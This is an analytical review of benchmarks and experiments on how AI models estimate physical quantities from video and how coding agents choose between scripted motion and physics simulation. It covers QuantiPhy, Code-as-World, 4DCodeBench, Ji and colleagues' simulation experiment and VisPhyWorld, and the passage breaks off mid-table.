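Many tests of physical understanding ask multiple-choice questions, such as which object will fall first. Liang, Ku and colleagues (2026) object that a model can often answer these without committing to any testable idea of the physics. Multiple choice also treats all wrong answers alike, so if a car is 3 metres long, an answer of 31 metres scores the same as 3.1 metres.

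*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests models on numerical answers instead. It has 3,355 questions about 569 short videos, which were simulated in Blender, filmed in a laboratory or taken from the internet. The model receives a video and one true quantity, such as the length of a car, and must give another, such as the car's speed at 2 seconds. It must return only the number and its unit.

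A short derivation is enough to answer these questions. In one video, a yellow car is 5.67 metres long. On screen it is 135 pixels long and 58 pixels wide, so its real width is 58/135 × 5.67, or 2.44 metres. The same scale converts speeds and accelerations from pixels to metres. For scenes where the distance from the camera changes, the question also gives depths.

The score gives partial credit. An answer earns a tenth of a mark for each of ten limits its error falls below: 90%, 80% and so on down to 10%, and then 5%. An answer that is 12% too high earns 0.8, and one that is 45% too high earns 0.5, so a model whose answers were all wrong by a little under half would score 50 out of 100. The paper's supplement lists stricter limits, starting at 50%, but the rules of the 2026 competition use the ones given here.

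Of the 21 models tested, ChatGPT-5.1 did best with 53.1, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 49.6. The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 46.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.8. People averaged 55.6, but they were estimating by eye, and software that located the objects exactly in each frame could do far better.

Li, Xiang and colleagues then changed the inputs on a subset of 161 questions, to find out what the models were using:

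| Model | Video and true quantity | No video | Quantity altered | Four-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 23.1 |

Without the video, the models could only guess from the text, yet most still kept more than two-thirds of their score. Cars, balls and people have familiar sizes and speeds, so an informed guess often falls within the wider error limits. ChatGPT-5 did better without the video, which suggests that it had trouble with the video.

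In the altered version, the researchers multiplied the given quantity by a factor between 0.001 and 700, which changes the correct answer by the same factor. Scores fell sharply, but the models must have used the new figure some of the time, because a model that ignored it and repeated its original answer would score only about 1, even if that answer had been perfect. The researchers' conclusion that the models mostly rely on memorized facts about the world is therefore a little too strong. A low score is also partly excusable when the prompt gives a car's length as 5,670 metres, since a sensible reader might take that for a typo.

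In one case study, a simulated basketball falls in what looks like an ordinary indoor court, but its acceleration is about 1 metre per second squared, roughly a tenth of Earth's gravity. The prompt gives the ball's true diameter, so nothing in the text is unusual. ChatGPT-5.1 answered that the acceleration was 9.8 and multiplied this by 1.5 seconds to get a speed of 14.7 metres per second. The multiplication is correct, and so is the law for a ball falling from rest on Earth, but the model took no measurements from the video. When derivations fail, it is often because the model states the physics correctly but uses the wrong numbers.

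Eighteen of the 21 models did worse with the four-step prompt, which was meant to help. It asked for the known object's size or motion in pixels, then the scale, then the target's size or motion in pixels, and then the answer in real units. The models probably did worse because errors in each step carry into the next. If a model measures the known length 10% too short and the target 10% too long, the final answer is 22% too high. Writing out the steps improves a derivation only if the model can do each step, and most of these models couldn't measure pixels reliably.

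ChatGPT-5.1 sometimes measured well when it had tools. In the yellow car example, which the researchers ran in the ordinary chat interface, the model used image-processing code to find the car's outline before calculating its width. Its behaviour varied a lot between runs, and the researchers chose representative ones, so the example shows only that the model could do this.

These scores are a year old. The website for the benchmark's NeurIPS competition (QuantiPhy, 2026) still lists the top frontier model as a little over two points behind people, but that matches ChatGPT-5.1's gap. Newer models have since been tested on a smaller version of the benchmark.

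### Models trained on simulated worlds

Real videos rarely come with the speeds and masses of the objects in them, which makes it hard to train a model to measure motion. Simulated scenes have exact values for everything, so Code-as-World, which the lab MirroS released in 2026, rebuilds real videos as simulations and then trains a vision-language model on questions about them.

A MarkTechPost article, republished by gmagazine, describes how the rebuilding works. An agent watches a video and proposes the objects in the scene, their masses, friction and starting speeds, and the camera. It writes these into a file that the physics engine MuJoCo can run. Other software tracks the objects in the video and estimates their depth. The agent compares the simulated scene with the footage at chosen frames, revises the file, and tries again, up to five times. If no version matches well enough, it discards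 the scene.

Five rounds of revision gave closer matches than picking the best of five independent attempts. This was also true when MirroS replaced the physics engine with an animation engine, which moves objects through stored poses without computing forces. Revision therefore helps whether the motion is simulated or described directly, but the comparison doesn't show which of these two approaches is better.

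MirroS trained its models in two stages. The first used about 73,000 questions on sizes, positions and motion measured in pixels. The second used questions in real units about 2,573 executable worlds, of which 988 came from videos and the rest from text descriptions. The finished model answers questions directly from the video, without building or running any of these worlds. *Code-as-World-VL-9B*, MirroS-Lab's page for one of the models, recommends using 16 frames.

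On the 159 public validation questions of *QuantiPhy*, the scores were:

| Model | Score | Score with pixel training only |
|---|---|---|
| Code-as-World, 27 billion parameters | 58.6 | not given |
| Code-as-World, 9 billion | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini-3.1 Flash | 54.8 | |
| Code-as-World, 4 billion | 50.6 | 44.2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 48.4 | |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.2 | |

The 9-billion model leads Gemini-3.1 Flash by about one question out of 159, which could easily be luck. The last column is better evidence because it compares models that differ only in whether they trained on the simulated worlds. That training added 4.5 points for the larger of the two models and 6.4 for the smaller. *SceneRuler* (2026) gives a score equivalent to 52.1 for an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B on the validation set, so the largest model may have gained a similar amount, although different researchers ran the two tests.

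These scores aren't comparable with the human average of 55.6, which comes from a different selection of questions. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 53.1 on the full benchmark but 48.4 on the validation questions, so the validation questions seem to be harder. The results show that a model can get better at answering directly by practising on simulated scenes, though so far only for rigid objects. They don't show that running a simulation is more reliable than answering directly, since every model in the table answered directly.

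### Practice on simulator-made problems

Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, used a similar idea for written problems, where the model gets all the numbers in the text and only has to do the physics. The researchers first tried giving language models a simulator as a tool, but the models often failed to write code that ran and was physically accurate, so the researchers used the simulator to generate the exercises instead.

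The program assembles random scenes out of pulleys, blocks, slopes, springs and similar parts, runs them in MuJoCo, and records what happens. It then turns the record into questions. In some, the model must find a result, such as the speed of block A after 3 seconds. In others, it must work out a missing mass from the result, or derive a formula with symbols in place of the numbers. During training, the model received a reward if its answer was within 5% of the simulator's value.

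A model could answer some of the questions correctly by oversimplifying the scene. For example, it might treat a block and the movable wedge under it as a single object and still get the right number. To catch this, the program reran each scene with an object removed or a joint locked. If the answer stayed the same, it discarded the question, which removed about 15% of them.

The models trained on roughly 6,400 questions (half as many for Qwen3-30B), with no problems from textbooks or exams. The researchers then tested them on new simulator-made questions and on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after training:

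| Model | Simulator-made questions | Olympiad mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8 → 12.5 | 5.7 → 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 → 16.3 | 10.7 → 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0 → 17.0 | 16.1 → 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9 → 21.9 | 19.8 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8 → 17.4 | 35.6 → 40.0 |

After the practice, each model solved three to six more of the 77 Olympiad problems. That would be weak evidence for a single model, but all five improved, and they also improved on 512 textbook problems. The practice seems to have taught them something about solving mechanics problems in general.

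Written derivations were also unreliable when these models answered the simulator-made questions. Even after training, the best model got within 5% of the simulator on only about a fifth of them. Qwen3-30B did much better on Olympiad problems. One possible reason is that Olympiad problems are written to have a neat solution, which a random arrangement of pulleys and springs often lacks.

These are small models, and the Qwen2.5 family dates from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are far better at long chains of reasoning, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well current models derive answers when the problem supplies the numbers. *QuantiPhy* tests a different skill, because a model that can solve every Olympiad problem may still misjudge a car's length in pixels.

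### When words are enough

A derivation is most useful when it replaces many steps with a few. To find the height of the ball's tenth rebound, a model can multiply 1.225 metres by 0.64 ten times, which gives 1.4 centimetres. Tracking the ball to that point in text, at one line per video frame, would take about 120 lines. With 99% accuracy per line, the chance of getting every line right is 30%.

Qualitative questions are easier still, because an answer can be right even when the numbers behind it are slightly wrong. Suppose someone asks whether the ball will clear a wall 1 metre high after its first bounce. The ball rebounds to 0.78 metres, so it won't, and the model that swapped two digits and got 0.70 metres would still be right. If the wall were 0.75 metres high, the same slip would give the wrong answer. A prediction in words is therefore safest when the result isn't close to the threshold.

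Conservation laws can relate the start of a motion to its end without describing what happens in between. A small block released from a height of 1 metre on a frictionless ramp reaches the bottom at 4.43 metres per second, whatever the shape of the ramp. A simulator would need the exact shape and hundreds of steps to get the same number.

The risk in such an argument is a wrong assumption at the start. If the object is a solid ball that rolls without slipping, two-sevenths of its energy goes into spinning, and it reaches the bottom at 3.74 metres per second. A model that leaves out the spin will predict a speed 18% too high, even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

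Conservation of energy also doesn't give the time the block takes to slide down. The block takes 0.90 seconds on a straight ramp at 30 degrees and 0.52 seconds on one at 60 degrees. Both times follow from a textbook formula, but most curved ramps need a numerical calculation.

A model can work out a collision between two pucks on paper, but the opening shot in pool, with sixteen balls, has too many contacts for that. Even two pucks colliding in a plane leave four unknowns, the speed and direction of each puck afterwards. Conservation of momentum gives two equations, and conservation of energy gives a third if no energy is lost. The fourth equation depends on exactly where the pucks touch.

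## Which method do coding agents choose when they are free to choose?

An agent that can run code doesn't have to work through a long calculation in text, but it does have to decide what kind of program to write. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from *4DCodeBench*, which has 200 videos and let agents pick their own method. About two-thirds of the solutions described the motion directly. Models differed widely in their choices, and the one that simulated most often came a close second overall to one that mostly used formulas.

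### The task

Half of the scenes are real videos of physics demonstrations, robots handling objects, and everyday events. Shen and colleagues made the other half with physics simulators, so they know the exact 3D position of everything in every frame. The scenes include rigid objects, soft solids, cloth, rope, water and sand. More than one object moves in 83% of them, and 66% contain more than one material.

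The researchers tested 18 models, counting GPT-6 Astra three times because it ran at low, high and maximum reasoning effort. Each attempted every scene once, for a total of 3,600 runs. Each agent started with the video, a fixed set of instructions and an empty folder, on a machine with one graphics processor. It had Blender, the usual Python libraries for numerical work, and Taichi and Warp, two libraries for writing fast simulations. It could render its scene, compare the result with the video and revise the code as often as it liked for up to six hours.

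Each agent had to submit a program that rebuilds the whole scene without opening the video. This rule stops agents from copying pixels, but they can still copy measurements, as in the fitted path for the ball.

The program also had to output a record tracking each piece of moving material from frame to frame. Most particle simulations already contain this record, but an agent that redraws a water surface in every frame has to work out separately where each bit of water went. This requirement may have made simulation slightly more attractive.

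The instructions require a reconstruction that is "both visually and physically consistent with the target". According to them, a grader will compare the agent's work with the video frame by frame and with the true 3D geometry, and flat imitations will lose many points. They list Blender and the simulation libraries as options without recommending either. They don't mention continuing the motion past the end of the clip or changing anything in the scene, so an agent only needed to match the clip to score well.

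### The scores

The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and averages five parts: appearance, motion in the image, depth, 3D shape in the first frame, and 3D motion. The last two apply only to the synthetic scenes, because nobody knows the true 3D positions in the real videos.

One measure of motion in the image is the overlap between the moving objects in the two videos, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the agent draws a square block 10 pixels wide but places it 5 pixels to one side of its correct position, the two squares share 50 pixels and cover 150 in total. The overlap is then about 0.33, even if the block has the right shape and speed.

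The score for 3D motion averages two measures, and a fitted path can score perfectly on both. The first measure pairs up pieces of material in the two scenes and compares their paths, allowing for some difference in timing. The second compares how far and in which direction the material moves between frames, without pairing up pieces.

If a submission fails to run or has the wrong format, it gets the worst possible score on every measure that needs the missing output. About 10% of submissions failed in some way, nearly all of them from models with downloadable weights. The overall score otherwise agrees well with human judgement. In a study with 76 participants and 3,587 side-by-side comparisons, people ranked the models in almost the same order as the overall score did.

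### What the agents chose

Shen and colleagues gave each solution one of four labels. Overall, 67% of the solutions were analytic, 19% were custom simulations, 10% used Blender's physics solvers and 3% used keyframes. The table orders the models by how often they wrote a custom simulation. A few solutions used other methods, so some rows don't add up to 100%.

| Model | Custom simulation | Blender physics | Analytic | Keyframed | Overall score | 3D motion |
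|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 15% | 22% | 2% | 0.778 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 16% | 25% | 7% | 0.717 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 45% | 6% | 45% | 4% | 0.563 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 22% | 27% | 7% | 0.741 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 25% | 10% | 56% | 7% | 0.596 | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 24% | 8% | 63% | 5% | 0.791 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19% | 14% | 56% | 4% | 0.473 | 0.36 |
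| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 14% | 8% | 73% | 5% | 0.765 | 0.69 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 14% | 13% | 70% | 3% | 0.435 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12% | 28% | 49% | 11% | 0.639 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 9% | 8% | 83% | 0% | 0.315 | 0.26 |
| MiniMax M3 | 8% | 15% | 74% | 1% | 0.339 | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 6% | 7% | 85% | 3% | 0.726 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 5% | 88% | 1% | 0.645 | 0.56 |
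| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5% | 0% | 93% | 2% | 0.669 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 2% | 4% | 94% | 0% | 0.188 | 0.13 |
| Muse Glimmer | 1% | 5% | 92% | 1% | 0.442 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.550 | 0.44 |

The pooled figure of 67% depends on which models the researchers included. The three Claude models wrote custom simulations for an average of 52% of scenes and analytic programs for 25%. The six OpenAI entries wrote simulations for an average of 9% and analytic programs for 84%. With more Claude models and fewer OpenAI ones, the researchers would have found that agents usually simulate.

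This difference may come partly from the programs the models ran in. Claude models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI models in Codex and Gemini in Antigravity, and each program has its own built-in instructions and tools. The program can affect the quality of a reconstruction. In *PhysCodeGym*, the same DeepSeek model scored 0.450 in Claude Code and 0.479 in Codex. The program could also affect the choice of method, but testing that would require running one model in several programs and comparing the methods it chose.

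A fitted path is also easier to adjust when the only goal is to match a clip. Suppose the earlier ball, which lands for the second time at 1.3 seconds, should land one frame later, at 1.33 seconds. In a fitted path, the agent can change that one number. In the simulator, it can raise the restitution from 0.80 to 0.83, but the ball then rebounds 6 centimetres higher. If the old rebound height matched the video, the new one doesn't, and the agent has to look for another cause of the late landing. That search can lead to a better model of the ball, but it takes more work.

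### What the labels cover

The analytic group is the largest and most varied. Splines through chosen poses are the most common kind, appearing in about a fifth of analytic solutions, and ballistic formulas appear in about a tenth. The kinds may overlap, since one program can use a ballistic formula for a ball and a spline for a robot's arm. Even if none overlap, the kinds that Shen and colleagues list cover only about two-thirds of the analytic solutions.

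Custom simulations and Blender physics make up 29% of all solutions. The ballistic programs also use a law of motion, and including them brings the total to about 36%. This is a fairer estimate of how often agents wrote a known physical law into their programs, though it could be too low because the solutions outside the listed examples may include other derived formulas.

Among the custom simulations, a little under half use an established method that the researchers could identify:

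| Method | What it does | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Position-based dynamics | Moves points, then corrects them to satisfy constraints such as fixed lengths | 136 |
| Material point method | Carries material on particles and computes forces on a grid | 111 |
| Discrete element method | Treats each grain as a separate body | 24 |
| Position-based fluids | Applies position-based dynamics to liquids | 21 |
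| Mass-spring systems | Connects points with springs | 15 |
| Finite element method | Divides a solid into small connected pieces | 14 |

The researchers classified the rest by signs in the code, most often an explicit loop over time steps. Such a loop shows that the program computes each state from the previous one, but the rule it applies may have little to do with physics. The label "custom simulation" therefore covers everything from a full solver for tearing solids to a few lines that slow an object down at each step.

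Agents that used Blender's physics mostly chose its simpler solvers. The researchers counted 105 uses of the rigid-body solver and 41 of the cloth solver, but only three of Mantaflow, Blender's solver for liquids and smoke. One possible reason is that Mantaflow doesn't track individual pieces of liquid, so agents that used it had to submit extra files to provide the required record of moving material.

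### A dam break, pasta and a torn loaf

Sometimes the scene largely determines the method. When a dam breaks, the water splits, splashes and joins up again, and no practical formula describes its surface. Shen and colleagues write that every model simulated their dam-break example with Mantaflow. They probably mean the few models whose results they show. They can't mean all 18, because they count only three uses of Mantaflow in the whole benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Terra never used a solver.

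For a scene with strands of pasta, almost all the models wrote a simulation based on position-based dynamics, which treats each strand as a chain of points with a fixed distance between neighbours. If that distance is 1 centimetre and two neighbours are 1.2 centimetres apart after a time step, the solver moves each of them 0.1 centimetres towards the other. Correcting one pair disturbs the next, so the solver repeats this along the strand several times. It then calculates the new speeds from how far the points have moved. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 added a search for nearby points so that strands would collide instead of passing through each other.

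The method suits pasta because the rule for a single strand is short and the same code handles any number of strands. With splines, an agent would have to choose a path for every strand and check that none of them cross.

The agents' solutions varied much more for a video of a loaf of bread tearing. Fable 5.1 used the material point method and gave each particle a threshold at which it breaks. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash joined the two halves with small connections that snap when stretched. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, moved the tip of the tear down the loaf as a direct function of time, without a solver. The bread separates behind the tip and stays whole ahead of it.

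All three programs can show a loaf tearing, but the cause of the tear differs. In Fable's program, the bread breaks wherever it stretches too far, so pulling harder should make it tear sooner. In Astra's program, the bread tears on a schedule, regardless of how hard it is pulled.

These examples suggest that agents simulate when describing the motion directly would take too much work, but that they disagree about when that is. The published counts are broken down by model, not by type of scene, so they can't show how often agents simulated water or cloth.

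### The same habit without a video

GPT-6 Astra also tends to script motion when it has no video to match. In *DyCraft*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked it for animations about a minute long from written descriptions, such as a barista serving coffee or a bottling line filling and capping bottles. The model ran in Codex and could use any method. The researchers found that agents in this setting "overwhelmingly favor kinematic scripting", which means setting positions directly without computing forces, but they don't report percentages.

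The habit here can't come from matching footage, because the agents had none. They were also told to make the scenes physically plausible, but Tan and colleagues describe objects that fell at a constant speed and liquids that were motionless cylinders. A single line of ballistic formula would have corrected the fall, so these scripts were cruder than many of the analytic solutions in *4DCodeBench*.

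The mix of tasks may account for some of this. Two-thirds of the 24 descriptions involved robots, people or animals, whose motion depends partly on decisions. Gravity and friction don't determine when a barista reaches for a cup, so a coding agent has to script at least that part of the motion. Scripting is harder to justify for the remaining third, which covered mechanisms and other physical events.

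### Do agents that simulate more score higher?

The two best models in *4DCodeBench* favored different methods. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort came first with a score of 0.791 and used analytic programs for 63% of scenes. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 0.778 and wrote custom simulations for 61%. Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher on 3D motion (0.75 to 0.73), but each model attempted each scene only once, so a gap that small could be luck.

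Other comparisons give mixed results. Qwen3.8 Flash simulated about as often as Fable 5.1 but finished eleventh. Its moving objects overlapped with the true ones better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.43, against 0.38 and 0.40), although both models beat it overall. GPT-6 Astra at low effort used analytic programs for 85% of scenes but finished just ahead of Claude Opus 5, which simulated two-thirds of the time, counting Blender's solvers. Astra also used about an eighth as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as Opus 5.

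Across all 18 rows, the rank correlation between the share of custom simulations and the overall score is 0.48, where 1 means both put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. If the two were unrelated, 18 independent models would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 4% of the time. The evidence here is weaker because the models aren't independent. Three are the same model at different settings, and several others come from the same company. Counting Blender's physics as simulation too lowers the correlation to 0.39.

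The share of custom simulations has a higher correlation with 3D motion, at 0.53, as we would expect if simulating makes motion more accurate. But it also has a correlation of 0.40 with the score for 3D shape in the first frame, when nothing has moved yet. The method an agent uses for motion should make little difference to that score, so much of the link between simulating and scoring well must have another cause.

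The most likely cause is general ability. A stronger model is better at estimating the camera's position and building the objects, and also at getting a complicated solver to work. A weaker model may avoid simulations because its attempts fail. In that case, the best models would simulate more and score higher even if simulating didn't help.

The three GPT-6 Astra entries use the same model at different effort levels. As effort rose from low to high to maximum, the share of its solutions that were custom simulations rose from 6% to 14% to 24%. Its overall score rose from 0.726 to 0.765 to 0.791, and its score for 3D motion rose from 0.63 to 0.69 to 0.73.

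The extra simulations are unlikely to explain most of that gain. Astra simulated about 36 more of the 200 scenes, an increase from 6% to 24%. Those scenes would have had to improve by about 0.36 each to raise the overall average by 0.065 on their own, but the average scene at low effort was only 0.27 short of a perfect score. Unless the newly simulated scenes started much worse than average, Astra must have improved on many others too. Its scores for appearance and first-frame shape also rose with effort, which suggests it used the extra time to improve the whole reconstruction.

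### Real and synthetic scenes

Most models did worse on real videos than on synthetic ones, especially those in the middle of the ranking. Appearance scores were lower, and so was accuracy on yes-or-no questions about each reconstruction, such as whether two objects touch. Agents used 17% fewer tokens on the real videos, so they didn't compensate with extra work.

Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the synthetic scenes, answering 88% of the questions correctly against Astra's 90%. The gap was wider on the real videos, at 78% against 85%. Opus's small lead in 3D motion comes entirely from the synthetic scenes, because the real videos have no 3D scores. On the real videos, Astra was ahead on both measures of motion in the image.

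Simulation may have an advantage on the synthetic scenes because simulators made them. At least 35 of the 100 came from programs that use the material point method, which is also one of the two methods that agents wrote most often. An agent that picks this method for such a scene uses the same kind of rule that produced the video, whereas real bread and sand don't follow such a rule exactly. The models' scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Opus 5.5 were worse at reading messy footage.

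Simulating doesn't guarantee a good result on synthetic scenes either. *SceneAgent* (Hollis, Fan and Yang, 2026) examines three difficult scenes from the benchmark: water rushing around pillars, a block of gel or liquid meeting a sphere, and a watermelon breaking on impact. Opus 5.5 did best on these scenes among the 18 original entries, but its overlap averaged only 31%, compared with 68% across the whole benchmark.

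The researchers then ran five agents on the three scenes, with and without a set of instructions and tools for rebuilding scenes. The instructions lead the agent to pick a suitable simulator for each material and to adjust it until it matches the video. The figures are average overlaps:

| Agent | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11.1% | 66.5% |
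| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.2% | 56.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 12.3% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.8% | 36.4% |

All five improved with the instructions, which cover not only simulation but also finding the camera's position, building the surroundings and checking the result. Without the instructions, Gemini 4 Argon used 7.1 of its 10.3 million tokens per scene on the simulation stage and still scored below 1%, so too little work on simulation does not explain its low score.

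Each agent attempted each scene only once, and results can vary a lot between attempts. Without the instructions, Opus 5.5 reached 52% in this test, compared with 31% on the same three scenes in the original benchmark, where it ran with different settings. That 21-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between models.

Shen and colleagues don't establish when simulation improves a reconstruction. They looked only at final submissions, so their results don't show how often an agent tried a simulation, failed to make it work and switched to splines. Agents may also choose formulas for scenes that are easy to describe and score well because those scenes are easy, which would make formulas look better than they are. Researchers have to set the method themselves to separate its effect from those of the model and the scene. Ji and colleagues did this by requiring simulation in some runs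 and leaving it optional in others.

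## Does requiring a physics simulation improve the result?

In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, videos were slightly better on average when agents had to simulate, but the gains were uneven. Liang, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *VisPhyWorld*, compared programs with and without a physics engine and concluded that models need one, but their measurements of motion don't support that conclusion.

### Required and optional simulation

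Ji and colleagues had a coding agent build and render a rough 3D scene in Blender. A video generator, Seedance 2.5, then used the render as a guide for the finished video. In half of the paired runs, the agent had to produce the motion with Blender's physics. Colliding objects needed collision shapes that made real contact, cloth needed the cloth solver and liquids needed the fluid solver. Setting up a solver without running it didn't count. In the other runs, the agent only had to make the motion physically reasonable, and it could use keyframes, predefined paths or simulation.

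The 94 tasks came from three benchmarks. The camera leaves a scene and returns to it in 33 tasks, people and objects perform complicated actions in 29, and pairs of objects go through simple physical processes in 32. Raters scored each finished video from 0 to 3 on four qualities, without knowing which settings had produced it.

The researchers made this comparison under five combinations of settings. In a coarse scene, a person is a cylinder with a ball for a head. A medium scene adds stiff limbs, and a fine one has joints. The video generator's prompt was the original task, a version that another model had enriched, or one that the coding agent wrote after inspecting its own scene. The table gives the average score with simulation required minus the average with simulation optional:

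| Scene | Prompt | Videos | Consistency | Following instructions | Physical plausibility | Naturalness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Original | 93 | −0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| Medium | Original | 94 | +0.043 | 0.000 | +0.160 | +0.128 | +0.082 |
| Fine | Original | 94 | −0.043 | +0.074 | +0.096 | +0.011 | +0.035 |
| Medium | Enriched | 80 | +0.200 | +0.250 | +0.062 | +0.012 | +0.131 |
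| Medium | Agent's own | 94 | +0.149 | +0.191 | +0.223 | +0.096 | +0.165 |

The mean rose in all five comparisons. If the requirement made no difference and each comparison was equally likely to go either way, all five would rise about once in 32 tries. But the gains are small. The largest gain in physical plausibility, 0.223, is equivalent to 21 of the 94 videos gaining one point each and the rest staying the same.

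The changes in physical plausibility look less convincing when split by type of task. This table leaves out the enriched prompt, because technical errors removed many of its physics videos:

| Scene and prompt | Returning to a scene | People and objects | Physical processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, original | +0.15 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Medium, original | +0.21 | +0.24 | +0.03 |
| Fine, original | +0.12 | −0.07 | +0.22 |
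| Medium, agent's own | +0.15 | +0.59 | −0.03 |

Requiring a simulation made almost no difference for physical processes in three of the four comparisons, even though it should have helped most with them. Agents that were free to choose may have simulated these tasks anyway. The motion may also have been simple enough that a scripted version looked just as good.

The largest gain came from tasks about people and objects, although Blender's solvers have little to do with how a person moves. In the same comparison, the score for following instructions rose by 0.62 on those tasks. There is no obvious reason a simulation would make a video follow its instructions better, so something else probably differed between the runs. The simulation requirement may have made agents work more carefully, since they also had to record their physical parameters, solver settings and failed attempts.

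Ji and colleagues say that the raters, batches of runs and allowed retries weren't fully matched. For example, if the raters who saw the optional runs were a little stricter, all five comparisons would shift in favour of simulation.

The scores may also be noisier than they seem. According to the paper, each video's score is the average of ten people's scores. An average over 32 videos could then be any multiple of 1/320. But every published average for the full set of 32 physics tasks is a multiple of 1/32, as would happen if each video had a single whole-number score.

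The experiment probably understates the effect of simulating, because agents could also simulate in the runs that didn't require it. If they simulated half of the tasks in those runs, and simulating helped equally in every task, a measured gain of 0.1 would mean a true gain of 0.2.

The video generator also affects what the raters see. It can change correctly simulated motion or hide flaws in a clumsy script. In one example from the paper, the agent's scene correctly showed a full overhead view, but a generator called MiniMax H3 replaced it with a slanted close-up.

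Using a programmed scene made a bigger difference than how the agent moved the objects in it. On the physical processes, Seedance scored 2.00 for plausibility on its own and between 2.53 and 2.75 with a programmed scene and the original prompt. On the tasks about people and objects, programmed scenes lowered the score from 2.21 to between 1.38 and 1.90, and coarse scenes lowered it the least. Ji and colleagues think this is mainly because a coarse scene leaves limb movements to the generator, while the generator can copy stiff animation from a more detailed scene.

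### Rebuilding scenes with and without an engine

In *VisPhyWorld*, the model sees two frames of a video, usually the first and the tenth. It can also get a list of the objects in the first frame, with their positions, sizes and colours. The model describes the motion in a few sentences, then writes a web page that builds the scene, sets the starting speeds, runs a simulation and records the result. If the page fails to run, the model gets the error message and one chance to fix the page. If the page fails again, a simple stock scene replaces it. About 98% of the programs ran without the stock scene.

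The 209 test scenes come from 108 templates and show balls, boxes and planks that slide, bounce, topple and collide. Most are 2D, but some are 3D. Physics engines generated all of them, which may favour programs that use a physics engine, as with the synthetic scenes in *4DCodeBench*. Liang and colleagues tested five models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

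The researchers also compared tools for drawing the scene. Three.js and P5.js are JavaScript drawing libraries that work easily with a rigid-body engine such as Cannon.js. SVG, a format for vector drawings, and Manim, a Python tool for animating mathematics, don't include a collision engine. Objects in the examples made with these two often stayed still or passed into each other. Liang and colleagues concluded that without a solver, models can't apply Newton's laws consistently and "instead revert to heuristic motion scripting".

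That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model can write its own simulator and draw the results with SVG or Manim, and the loop for the bouncing ball takes only a few lines. Newer agents often do this, as the custom simulations in *4DCodeBench* show. The drawing library also affects the result. An AI judge scoring from 1 to 10 gave Gemini 3 Pro's scenes 3.80 with Three.js and 2.35 with P5.js, although both had access to an engine. A gap between Three.js and SVG could therefore come from the drawing library as well as from the physics.

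The paper's own stress test also doesn't show the advantage that the paper describes. GPT-5 rebuilt scenes with Three.js, P5.js, SVG, Manim and Blender, and the test measured how far the motion was from the original. The error was 30.06 with SVG and 31.08 with Three.js, so the version without an engine did slightly better. The measurement is a poor test of physics, so this result doesn't show that engines are useless.

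### Why a frozen picture can score well

The stress test measures error using optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel from one frame to the next. Software estimates the flow in the original video and in the rebuilt one, then averages the difference over all the pixels. A lower error is supposed to mean better motion.

Suppose a ball covers 400 pixels and moves 20 pixels to the right between two frames. If the rebuilt video is frozen, its motion is wrong by 20 pixels at each of those 400 pixels. If the rebuilt ball instead moves correctly but is a full ball's width too high, the motion is still wrong by 20 at the 400 pixels where the ball should be. It is also wrong by 20 at the 400 pixels where the rebuilt ball appears, because the original has no motion there. The total error is twice that of the frozen video.

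In the main results, for example, Qwen3-VL-Plus with P5.js had the lowest error, at 20.82, while every other entry had an error above 32. But its scenes looked so little like the originals that the AI judge gave them 1.46 out of 10. Liang and colleagues explain that the model can get low errors by producing static or empty videos.

The paper illustrates this with a collision scene, but it calls Qwen's flow error of 121.30 low compared with GPT-5's 118.66, when Qwen's is higher. The example still shows a large gap in the judge's scores, 10 for GPT-5's video and 4 for Qwen's, even though their flow errors differed by only 2%.

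The problem also appears when the researchers gave the models less information. In one test they removed the list of objects, and in another they removed the later frame, so that the models had to predict the motion from a single picture:

| Model | What was removed | Flow error (lower is better) | Judge's score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
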